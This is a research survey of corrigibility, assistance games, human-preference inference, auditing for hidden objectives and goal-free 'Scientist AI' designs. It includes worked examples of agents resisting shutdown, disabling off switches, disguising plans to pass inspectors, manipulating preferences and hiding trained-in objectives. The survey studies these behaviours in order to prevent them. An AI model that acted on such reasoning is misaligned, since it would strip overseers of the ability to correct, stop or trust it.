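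Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a safety layer for utility-maximising agents and uses a formal model to prove that the layer works in a large set of non-hostile universes. In a hostile universe, outside forces might be strong enough to break it. These agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, whereas an indifferent agent would not.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference part of the objective. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, with weights far enough apart that the higher-weighted scores dominate. From highest weight to lowest, the scores are for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The deference score is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.

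In the example with the papers, suppose the weight on the task is 1. Even if the person is always wrong, asking scores only 7 points worse than acting. The deference score gives asking an advantage of twice its own weight, so any weight above 3.5 makes the robot ask, whatever the person's error rate. Nayebi's conditions require much larger weights, which are enough for every plan worth between −15 and 15. His theorem holds for people who make mistakes and for any division of knowledge between the person and the robot, including the cases in which Garber's group found that more information led to less deference.

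The robot now asks about everything, including plans it is certain about, and does what it is told even when it is right to think that the person is wrong. Compared with the robot that asks only when its payoff makes that worthwhile, this does no better with the papers and sometimes does worse:

| Person's error rate | Robot that asks if it expects to gain | Robot with built-in deference |
|---|---|---|
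| 0% | asks, worth 7 | asks, worth 7 |
| 20% | asks, worth 4.7 | asks, worth 4.7 |
| 50% | acts, worth 2.5 | asks, worth 1.25 |
| 70% | acts, worth 2.5 | asks, worth −1.05 |

In the last row, a fully corrigible robot does net harm. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people guarantees the other. To guarantee both, he assumes that people switch the agent off whenever their information suggests this would be better, and that being off is not itself harmful on average.

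Like LeCun's guardrails, built-in deference is part of the written objective, so its designers have to correctly define what counts as waiting for approval, an honest statement and a working switch. Nayebi proves that if the agent makes only small errors in learning each score and in planning, the probability of a violation is proportionally small. So the designers have to get a few narrow definitions nearly right, which should be easier than listing everything people care about.

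The two approaches can also be combined. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as an assistance game in which the machine can defer to a shutdown instruction, block it or cause it. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outrank any amount of another. Nayebi's weights do this approximately.

The robot without built-in deference does better in the table because the calculations treat its own probabilities as correct. Suppose the robot believes there is a 97% chance that the papers are clutter, when the real chance is 30%. It then asks only if the person's error rate is below about 4%. If that rate is 10%, the robot throws the papers out without asking, and the true expected value is −7.5. A robot with built-in deference would ask the same person, and the true expected value would be 1.65.

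## When the model of human preferences is itself wrong

The robot that was 97% sure the papers were clutter had a badly wrong prior, but a few corrections could still have changed its estimate, because research notes were among the possibilities it considered. Designers can make worse mistakes when they replace a fixed objective with a distribution over objectives. They then have to specify which objectives the agent considers possible, and a human model that connects each objective to what people would do if they held it. An error in either can persist however much evidence the agent sees.

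### An objective missing from the list

Suppose the designers thought a stack of papers could be only two things. In their model, it is clutter with probability 0.7, and throwing it out is worth 10 points. With probability 0.3 it is old newspapers that somebody half meant to read, and throwing it out is worth 2. But this stack is research notes, which the designers forgot about, so throwing it out is really worth −15.

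The robot values the plan at 7.6 on average. It is certain that the plan is good, though not how good. Asking is useful only if the plan might be bad, so the robot has no reason to leave its switch alone.

Suppose the person reaches the switch anyway, repeatedly, and the robot updates after each press. Under the robot's model, people are noisily rational with β = 0.2 and stop a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.2U)). This probability is 12% for clutter, 40% for newspapers and 95% for notes. The last column of the table is for a robot whose designers included research notes on the list with a probability of just 1%.

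| Presses of the switch | Estimated value, notes not on the list | Estimated value, notes at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −2.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | −10.2 |

With notes on the list, three presses are enough to make the robot drop the plan. Without them, no number of presses is enough. The robot concludes that the papers are probably newspapers and that the person keeps making the same mistake. Its estimate falls toward 2 but can't become negative, because it is an average of positive numbers. The calculation treats every press as a fresh decision, but somebody who presses three times has probably made one judgement, so a careful robot would learn more slowly than the last column suggests.

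### Carey's sign error

Carey (2017) formalized this problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is the older name for assistance games). A robot can carry out a plan or choose an alternative worth 1 point. The plan is worth 2 − 52θ points, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the plan is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so that robot values the plan at 2 or 54.

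The faulty robot has the right uncertainty about θ, and it listens to the person's orders to learn the correct value. But it rates the plan above the alternative under both values, so it carries out the plan whatever it hears. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50 points. Even if the person gives the best possible orders, the game is worth about −1 to them on average.

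Letting people order the robot to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot scores 0 for shutting down and expects at least 2 for continuing. Carey designed the game to show this. If the bad outcome took away 20 points instead of 50, people would gain slightly on average, though the faulty robot would still ignore the order.

The theorem that asking is never worse assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct, so it doesn't apply here. Carey thinks this assumption fails in exactly the cases a shutdown button is for. People want to press the button when something in the machine has gone wrong, and that something may be the prior or the reward formula.

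Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey a shutdown order. People can now order the alternative every time and shut down any robot that goes ahead with the plan anyway, which yields 0.9 on average. The improvement disappears if the robot can reach its goal without passing through a state where the button works, since a faulty robot will take that route. Rewarding the robot for shutting down has the same drawbacks as for the coffee robot. Too large a reward makes working robots shut down too, and one that exactly compensates the robot doesn't stop it if it gains anything by avoiding the button.

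Carey instead asks for a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for engineers to verify and that keeps working when there are large errors elsewhere. This suits well-founded AI, since engineers are much more likely to prove a small module correct than a whole prior. The rest of the agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thought it feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but didn't construct one.

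### Orders the robot can't explain

Robots that learn from orders have the same weakness. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, uses it to estimate what the person wants, and then decides whether to obey. If its models are right and the person sometimes gives bad orders, the robot does better than one that always obeys. But it obeys an order only if that order is the best choice under at least one objective it considers possible.

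Suppose a heating robot can set a room to 16, 20 or 24 degrees, and its designers assumed that people's comfort either rises or falls steadily with temperature. Under that assumption, people who like warmth want 24, people who like the cold want 16, and nobody wants 20 most. However many times a person asks for 20 degrees, the robot treats the request as a mistake and picks 16 or 24.

In simulations, Milli and colleagues varied how many features of each option the robot took into account. Robots with too few features obeyed less than they should have, and people could be worse off with them than with a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than a correctly designed robot but ended up performing just as well. So designers who aren't sure which features matter should include too many rather than too few. Extra features require more computation, though,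 and computation already limited CLIPS to a handful of goals.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot starts by obeying every order (the first ten in the experiments). For each order, it finds the objective that best explains it and checks whether that objective would have led to the same action. If the actions often differ, the list of features is probably missing something, and the robot obeys from then on. The heating robot would fail the test at the first request for 20 degrees. Carey's faulty robot should fail it too, since its formula implies that nobody would ever order the alternative.

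Carey objects that the test relies on the robot's world model. A robot's model might have a single action, "stop", that covers both pausing and switching off. When people tell the robot to switch off, it records "stop", and it predicts their orders perfectly. After passing the test, it is free to act on its own judgement, and whenever it decides to stop, it pauses instead of switching off.

### What behaviour can't reveal

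With a complete list of objectives, the agent would still need the right human model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't supply one. Take the person who carries rubbish to the bin by the detour and never breaks the vase. Several explanations fit:

| What the person values | How the person chooses |
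|---|---|
| An intact vase | Picks the best route |
| A broken vase | Always picks the worst route |
| Nothing at all | Takes the detour out of habit |
| Doing exactly what they do, for its own sake | Picks the best action at each step |

All four predict the same trips. Watching for longer doesn't separate them, because the proof assumes that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some way of choosing produces that behaviour from that reward function. Without further assumptions, whatever the robot does, it can't rule out a reward function under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

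When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that this preference makes matters worse. Once a program describes the behaviour, the "habit" explanation takes only a few more lines. An explanation that people would accept as reasonable also has to include the strength of each of the person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a reasonable explanation would have to include that difference. The explanation in which the person wants the vase broken is about as simple as the one in which they want it intact, because it adds only two minus signs.

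The proof that the reversed explanation is equally simple is solid, given a sensible programming language. The claim that reasonable explanations are more complicated is a conjecture, supported mostly by informal arguments.

In practice, nobody builds a robot that concludes its owners hate vases and are perfectly irrational. The noisily rational model excludes that explanation by assumption, and CLIPS inferred people's goals quite well with a model of this type. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as choosing well and no observation can establish them. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since we constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Asking people what they want also requires assumptions. An answer is behaviour too, and the robot must assume something about how honest and well informed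 the answer is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently when the questions come in a different order.

### How accurate the human model has to be

If designers have to make assumptions about people, some of those assumptions will be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the usual human models can tolerate when the learner has unlimited data.

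A model in which people always act optimally is not robust to any error. The noisily rational model is much more robust, because the robot still infers a reward function that ranks every policy correctly when designers choose the wrong β. If designers only need the robot to identify the best policies, people may make mistakes in any pattern, as long as they take the best action in each situation more often than any other.

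Systematic weaknesses violate that condition. Someone who knows they would be better off going to bed at eleven may still stay up later most nights. A robot that models people as noisily rational would conclude that this person prefers staying up, even though it leaves them tired, and would help them do it.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. Suppose a farmer gives up a day's rest, worth 1 point, to sow a crop that will ripen in 100 days. If the farmer's daily discount factor is 0.99, the harvest must be worth at least 2.7 points when it comes. A robot that assumes 0.95 calculates that it is worth at least 169. If the harvest is actually worth 5 points, the farmer would give up five days' rest to save the ripe crop, but the robot would have the farmer give up more than a hundred. Designers usually choose the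 discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and any error compounds with each day of waiting.

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate required the inferred reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true reward, and expected small errors in the discount factor to do little harm. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between two reward functions, which is zero if they rank all policies the same way. They conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function". Their definition of robustness covers every reward function a person might have, so it describes the worst case. A designer who can rule out most reward functions in advance may do better, but the result then depends on the list of possible objectives.

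Even with a correct human model, the inferred reward is guaranteed to yield the right optimal policies only in the environment where the robot watched people. In a new house where actions have different effects, optimizing that reward may lead to the wrong actions.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

Some researchers hoped that uncertainty would protect against such mistakes, because a robot that knows it may be wrong should let people stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Problem of fully updated deference* that this protection does not last. Suppose a powerful machine thinks people have one of three objectives, each equally likely, and that pursuing the wrong one is worth nothing. People know which is right, but they are less capable than the machine and, acting alone, would achieve 60% of what is possible.

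| The machine's option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pursue its best guess now | 0.33 |
| Let people switch it off and carry on without it | 0.60 |
| Avoid being switched off, learn which objective is right, then pursue it | about 1 |

The last option makes the machine resist being switched off, which it would otherwise readily accept. The machine studies people until it has nothing more to learn, and then has no reason to defer to them. Even before it finishes learning, it has a reason to protect itself if it can foresee that it will one day know enough.

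*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a machine whose objective is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People are useful to it only until it asks them the colour and someone answers "red".

The example depends on a very bad list of objectives, which is Ivan Vendrov's main point in his reply, *Updated Deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*. If one of the machine's three objectives is the true one, the machine is right that switching it off would be a loss, and people should be glad that it carries on. Its resistance is harmful only if the true objective isn't on the list or the machine's beliefs are mistaken in some other way. Vendrov says designers must give the true objective a probability above zero. Such a prior is easy to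 describe, because it can include every possible program, but calculating with it may be intractable.

I think Vendrov is right about where the fault lies, but the insurance still fails. In the first comment under his post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains that many people expect the prior to be wrong, so they want a machine that accepts correction. A machine that accepts correction only when its prior is right gives them no extra protection. Vendrov agreed with most of this. On this reading, fully updated deference is the problem of the missing research notes on a larger scale. Evidence accumulates until the machine settles on the best objective on its list, and it then treats people who object as mistaken.

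Yudkowsky says that to avoid this, the machine would have to believe that its conclusion will be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including people's wish to switch it off. He compares such a belief to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death predicts that whichever city you flee to will be the wrong one. He doesn't know how to write one down for a machine.

### Whether the uncertainty ever ends

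Russell responded in the same blog post that the machine starts with a weak prior and converges gradually. As long as it might learn more, it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. It could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero.

Bayesian updating never turns a positive probability into zero, but a robot can stop deferring while it is still uncertain. As in Neth's hotel example, a robot that is confident enough will bypass anyone who sometimes errs. In the example of the papers that were either clutter or research notes, a robot whose remaining doubt is one in a thousand would ask only someone who errs less than about once in 670 decisions. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in reply to Russell, saying that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before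 it is certain.

Some of a robot's doubt about the objective may be impossible to remove. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a person's action is best under both the true objective and a rival one, a robot that sees the action can't become sure which objective is true, even if the person almost never errs. This doubt doesn't make the robot defer either, since a robot that can't learn more acts as if its objective were fixed.

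The reply is stronger for new questions. A robot that has worked in a house for years may know its owners' tastes very well and still have no idea what is in a stack of papers that arrived this morning. It asks because it is very uncertain and the person knows the answer. It can keep asking indefinitely, as long as people know things it can't find out more reliably in another way. This condition holds for today's assistants, but much less clearly for the machine Yudkowsky is talking about, which can read the papers, remember every conversation and predict what the person will say.

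Russell also argued that a prior doesn't have to be perfect. If it leaves out the true objective but includes one that is 0.1% different, he argued, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Whether this holds depends on what "0.1% different" means. If the two objectives never disagree about any policy by more than 0.1% of the full range of values, then by the bound derived for an optimal planner, people lose at most 0.2% of that range. But an objective that matches the true one on 999 attributes and leaves out the thousandth may also look 0.1% different, and optimising it strongly can be disastrous.

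Christiano describes a more modest version of Russell's view. Working out people's values may be too hard in the limit, but cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that the best available prior at each stage is good enough for the machines at that stage. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a brief period, or if machines do much of the cognitive science. This approach requires designers to keep replacing the prior, but an agent that has settled on its current prior has the same incentive to resist a replacement as it has to resist any other change to its objective.

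### Preferences that the agent can change

An assistance game draws θ once at the start and keeps it fixed. Real preferences change, and assistants can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, introduces the dynamic-reward Markov decision process to model this. It has one reward function for each value of θ, and the agent's actions can affect which θ a person has. The same event can therefore be good by one of the person's reward functions and bad by another, and designers have to decide which one to use.

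Suppose the tidying robot could give up half a point to praise uncluttered rooms until the household no longer cared about the vase. The household values the vase at 20 points now and would value it at nothing afterwards.

| What the robot does | By the household's present preferences | By its preferences afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the detour and says nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Changes their minds, then takes the direct route | −14.5 | 5.5 |

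A robot that serves people's later preferences manipulates them. Serving their present preferences avoids this, but the robot then keeps protecting the vase after they have grown tired of it on their own. Designers could tell the robot to do only what both sets of preferences approve of, but it would then refuse to help a child who dislikes reading come to love it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural definitions of alignment for this setting and report that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. They also show that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence.

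Keeping θ fixed in the robot's model removes the choice and the reason to persuade anyone, because in that model persuasion can't change what people want. But the robot may still influence people by accident. If its remarks about clutter changed the household's mind, it would take their new carelessness as evidence that the vase never mattered. CLIPS avoided a similar mistake by not counting its own actions as evidence.

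Designers also can't simply forbid manipulation and allow persuasion. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they choose badly by their own reward function. Applying this definition requires knowing people's reward function and where their reasoning goes wrong, and the machine can't infer both from people's behaviour alone.

### Whether preferences are the right target

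Everything so far assumes that people have preferences to find, and that a machine that finds them should satisfy them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), whose lead author, Tan Zhi-Xuan, also led the work on CLIPS, disputes both assumptions. It argues that preferences leave out much of the content of human values, that a single utility number can't represent values people are unable to compare, and that expected utility theory provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable.

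Someone may be unable to choose between keeping a late parent's papers and clearing the room for a new baby. If the two options were exactly equal in value, adding $10 to one would settle the choice. It usually doesn't, so the options are neither equal nor ranked. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that people can rank any two options or call them equal, and without that assumption no single utility function U describes what this person wants. A robot that assigned a number to each option anyway could choose based on the $10.

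Russell can answer part of this. He defines preferences broadly, as rankings of whole futures, so they include anything people care about, including fairness, duties and promises. His answer doesn't cover a person who has no complete ranking. For that person, an engineer could give the agent a set of utility functions and let it act alone only when all of them agree. In the papers' setting, the agent would leave the decision to the person when they disagree, and it would still have this reason to defer after it finished learning.

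Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A tidying robot would behave as people expect of a good housekeeper, who doesn't throw out somebody else's papers without asking, even when fairly sure the owner wouldn't mind. The robot wouldn't have to infer anyone's private utility function to follow that rule, and householders could read the rule and object to it.

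But people would still write the standards, and they could leave things out. A code for housekeepers drawn up before anyone owned a robot might not mention recording conversations to predict what the family wants. A role does limit what a machine is for, which leaves fewer considerations to cover, so the approach looks most promising for assistants with a narrow job. For a machine with a very broad role, the people negotiating the standards would have to anticipate nearly as much as the designers of a complete objective.

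## What a readable design adds to finding and correcting a wrong objective

Designers will probably leave something out, whether they give an agent a score, a list of possible objectives or a code of conduct. It then matters how soon somebody notices and whether they can correct it. People who understand an agent's parts can read its objective, check which objectives it considers possible, watch how the probabilities of those objectives change, examine a plan before the agent carries it out, and edit the objective knowing that the edit took effect. All of this is hard with an opaque agent.

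### Reading the objective and the alternatives

People can miss errors when they read an objective. Seven of nine reward functions in papers on self-driving cars ranked a crash above staying parked, even though expert reviewers had read most of the papers. Readers also won't notice that an objective omits something they never thought of, such as leaving a vase unbroken.

A readable world model helps because a program can compare it with the objective and list everything the objective doesn't mention. The tidying robot's map shows walls, rubbish, a bin and a vase, so the list would contain the walls and the vase. The household then only has to recognise the vase as something they care about, which is easier than remembering it unprompted. The method gets harder to use as models grow. If the model of a house has 2,000 variables and the objective mentions 30, somebody has to look through the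 other 1,970. The list also can't include anything the model leaves out, so if a watering controller models only soil and crops, the well would not be on its list.

The list doesn't help people find a term that has the wrong weight, like the collision penalty in CARLA. People find those mistakes by working out what behavior the objective leads to. An engineer with a readable world model can do this before anyone builds the machine, as Booth and colleagues did when they ran an exact planner on their participants' rewards.

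If the agent is uncertain about the objective, people also need to see the alternatives it considers. The designers who forgot about research notes could have seen that something was wrong, without thinking of notes, by checking whether any objective on the robot's list made throwing out the papers worse than being switched off. None did, so the robot had no reason to leave its off switch alone.

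Asking a similar question reveals Carey's sign error, because the faulty robot rated its plan above the alternative under every objective it considered. But a list of objectives that passes this check can still be incomplete. For example, a robot might consider that the papers could be notes but not that the vase on top of them matters.

### Watching for the moment the agent stops asking

Uncertainty about the objective and a readable design each make up for a weakness in the other. If people read a planner's fixed objective and see that it's wrong, the planner may still have a reason to stop them from changing it. An agent that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to accept the correction, but that reason can disappear as it learns. If the agent is also readable, people can check that it is uncertain and measure how much uncertainty is left.

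In the example with the papers, throwing out clutter is worth 10 points and throwing out research notes is worth −15. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that the papers are clutter:

| Probability of clutter | Gain from asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.5 | 39% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 97% | 0.45 | 4% |
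| 99% | 0.15 | 1.5% |

If the people in the house are wrong one time in ten, the robot stops asking once it is more than 93% sure. Its designers can calculate that figure in advance and set an alarm at 90%. When the alarm goes off, they can look up which observations raised the robot's confidence and decide whether those observations justified the increase.

Probabilities can also settle on the wrong answer, and a readable model of human behavior can reveal this. After five presses of its switch, the robot whose list of possibilities did not include research notes concluded that the papers were probably old newspapers. Yet its own model of how people behave gave five presses in a row only about a 0.3% chance, and would have given them a 78% chance if the papers were notes. An engineer who tracked how well the robot predicted people would see that something was missing from its list, but not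 what.

### Reading a plan before it runs

Like George Dantzig's diet program, a planner can present its chosen actions with their predicted results and wait for approval. The coffee robot's owners would then see "disable the off switch" in its plan and would presumably reject that step.

Other harmful plans consist entirely of steps that look harmless. Suppose each watering of a field lowers the village well by one centimetre. A plan for 20 fields, each watered 30 times in a season, lowers it by six metres, although nobody would object to any single watering. If the world model includes the well, the villagers can ask for its predicted level at the end of the season. With a larger plan, they would have to know which of thousands of predicted quantities to ask about.

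Inspection also filters plans, and a planner can search for ones that pass. Suppose 10,000 harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one, and an inspector would mistake one in a thousand of them for harmless. If the planner offers its next-best plan after every rejection, a harmful plan will almost certainly pass before the harmless one comes up. It is safer to return the matter to the designers after the first rejection, because the inspector then sees only the top plan and has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly passing it.

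That protection fails if the planner's world model includes the inspector. Instead of proposing to disable the switch, the coffee robot would propose to lock the kitchen door, which scores just as well and which the inspector might take as a way to keep the cat out. A robot uncertain about the objective would have some reason to explain its plan clearly, because approval from someone who misunderstood the plan would be poor evidence that the plan was good.

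### Searching for an objective nobody can read

A planner's designers could look up its objective, but people have to search for a language model's objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a game in which researchers tried to discover a model's hidden objective. That objective involved exploiting biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, even when it is inappropriate.

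*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a later method for finding words that fine-tuning has made a model favour. The method picked out "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the biases. These are good clues, but somebody still has to work out what connects recipes with computer code. In a readable planner, the objective would contain the aim of pleasing reward models, and the world model would contain the belief about chocolate.

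Asking the model directly doesn't reliably show whether it has a hidden objective. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked a model with an objective of this kind and the ordinary Llama 3.3 model 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training. The ordinary model falsely confessed on 4 of them, agreeing, for example, that it had a hidden objective and a goal it wasn't supposed to disclose to users.

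Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested on a larger scale how much access to a model's internals helps. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right:

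| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper gets the target to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper writes openings that the target's replies must begin with | 51.6% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools requires access to the model's internals. The five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

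So access to a model's internals wasn't enough to read its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes made little use of a tool, sometimes couldn't tell useful results from noise, and sometimes failed to guess correctly despite good evidence. In a planner with a written objective, an engineer knows what each number means without having to interpret it.

The results may not apply to every investigator or model. A more capable investigator might make better use of the internals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results from auditing games vary with how researchers trained the model, and it's unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. Some hidden behaviours were also easy to find without special tools. The investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs just by chatting with the model.

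### Checking that a correction worked

When the tidying robot's designers learn about the vase, they can add a penalty for breaking it, run the planner again and see that it now chooses the detour, all before the robot moves. The proof that the planner is optimal still holds.

*AuditBench* shows how a correction to a learned model might seem to work when it hasn't. Sheshadri and colleagues taught models particular behaviours, then trained them not to admit to those behaviours, to make the models harder to audit. After this, the models confessed far less often, but all of them still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model. A developer who trained away a model's worrying answers could hide its behaviour in the same way by accident and believe that the objective had changed.

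More precise edits are possible. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted three objectives in each of two language models. One was to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and another was to argue for the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles. The researchers found internal features that were most active on text naming the planted objective. When they suppressed those features strongly enough, the rate at which the models showed the objectives fell from 100% to zero. But because they had planted the objectives, they had test prompts that reliably brought each one out, which a developer who doesn't know the objective would lack.

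Editing the objective is also less certain to work in a planner with learned parts. AlphaGo's search relies on a network that estimates how good each position is. If engineers changed what counted as winning, the network would keep basing its estimates on the old rules until they retrained it. In AssistanceZero, the network could choose actions just as well with the search turned off, so changing only the readable part would leave much of the behaviour unchanged.

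### Carlsmith on transparency

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a powerful AI will at some point have the chance to do something catastrophic, and people will be relying on it to refuse. They can't safely test this by giving it the real opportunity, because they might not be able to recover if it accepts. They have to predict its behaviour from situations that are safe to test, which is easier if they understand how it reaches decisions.

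If a planner is readable, engineers can calculate what the agent would do without testing it. For example, they can find out whether the coffee robot would disable its off switch without giving it access to the switch. But the calculation can be wrong if the planner's world model is wrong, and the model is likely to be least accurate for situations that nobody has seen before.

Carlsmith describes three routes to transparency, including open agency and interpretability. Open agency builds a transparent agent out of parts that remain opaque. He compares it to a corporation whose employees must write honest memos about their plans. It works only if the memos record what really drives the decisions, and he expects it to be slower or more expensive than letting the system reason without this constraint. Interpretability tries to make trained networks themselves understandable. He considers it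 useful, but very far from thorough enough to justify high confidence.

The third route is a new paradigm that doesn't rely on machine learning. Carlsmith sums up one version as "make AI good-old-fashioned again". People who write a program understand its mechanism, so they don't have to reverse-engineer it. This route is close to what Russell wants, although a well-founded agent with learned parts also has something in common with the corporation. Carlsmith calls it by far the most speculative route, because no alternative is nearly as powerful as current machine learning. He suggests people might build roughly human-level systems with today's methods and use them to find a better paradigm before anyone builds superintelligence. Even then, a superhuman system might think in concepts that people can't understand.

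The two approaches leave people with different problems. Carlsmith breaks the task of giving an AI safe motivations into four steps:

1. Make the AI follow instructions in situations that are safe to test.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking this good behaviour.
3. Make sure that the good behaviour carries over to dangerous situations.
4. Write instructions that rule out dangerous behaviour.

He is very worried about the second step and expects the fourth to be the easiest. The King Midas problem belongs to the fourth step, and he now thinks it is a relatively small part of the whole.

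His optimism about the fourth step depends on the AI interpreting instructions with common sense, as a human butler would. Most of the behaviour he fears, such as killing people or sabotaging research, is so obviously unwanted that a plain instruction could forbid it. Trustworthy AIs could also test the instructions against a huge range of scenarios. An expected-utility planner doesn't interpret its written objective with common sense. It is certain to pursue that objective, but somebody has to define "harm" in terms its world model can represent. A language model has a much better grasp of what people mean by "don't hurt anyone", but nobody can be sure that it will obey. CLIPS is an attempt to combine the language model's grasp of meaning with the planner's certain pursuit of its objective, though only for a handful of goals.

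### Removing the goal

Another response to wrong objectives is to build a system that has none. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions. It keeps the intelligence, but it can act only by giving probabilities and is designed to have no goals.

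The system has two components, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories of cause and effect, written in ordinary or formal language, and gives more weight to theories that are short and explain the data well. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting probability. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaging over the theories. For any consistent question, the theories and their weights determine a single correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for the effects that answer would have. More computing power should bring the estimate closer to the correct probability.

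People could read the theories, but they generally could not read the network that draws conclusions from them. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large neural network. They plan to let people ask for increasingly detailed explanations of an answer, but they expect the network's quick, intuitive estimates to remain hard to interpret.

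A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the probability of harm is too high. Suppose the tidying robot plans to throw out the papers, and its owners have forbidden it to damage anyone's property. There is a 90% chance that by "property" they meant only things that could be sold, and a 10% chance that they meant anything its owner would miss. If there is a 30% chance that the papers are research notes, which their owner would miss but couldn't sell, the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the plan. A system that assumed the more likely meaning would have allowed it.

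People still have to set the limit, and a limit of 5% would not save the papers. They also have to define harm. Averaging over several meanings of a badly worded rule makes it less dangerous, but only if one of those meanings covers the harm, just as a robot that is uncertain about its objective needs the right one among those it considers. So people would still have to write part of an objective, though it would cover much less than everything they care about.

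Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. They propose using the Scientist AI itself to screen questions and answers for danger, but say that technical measures would not be enough without laws and international agreements.

Even an honest prediction can change what it predicts. For example, an election forecast might change the result. One remedy is to ask for the probability in an imagined world where nobody sees the answer. But if that world contradicts the system's data, the probability may be undefined, in which case any answer would count as correct. They also argue that the preference for short theories would work against hidden agendas, since a theory ten bits longer would start out 1,024 times less probable. They say this needs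 more research.

A guardrail has the same difficulty as a person who inspects plans, because a capable agent may search for actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. This is a demanding requirement, since nobody has built the design at that scale. So far, researchers have tried the methods for learning theories only in particular domains, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to write. In the shorter term, Bengio and colleagues plan to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, which would give weaker assurances than one trained from scratch.
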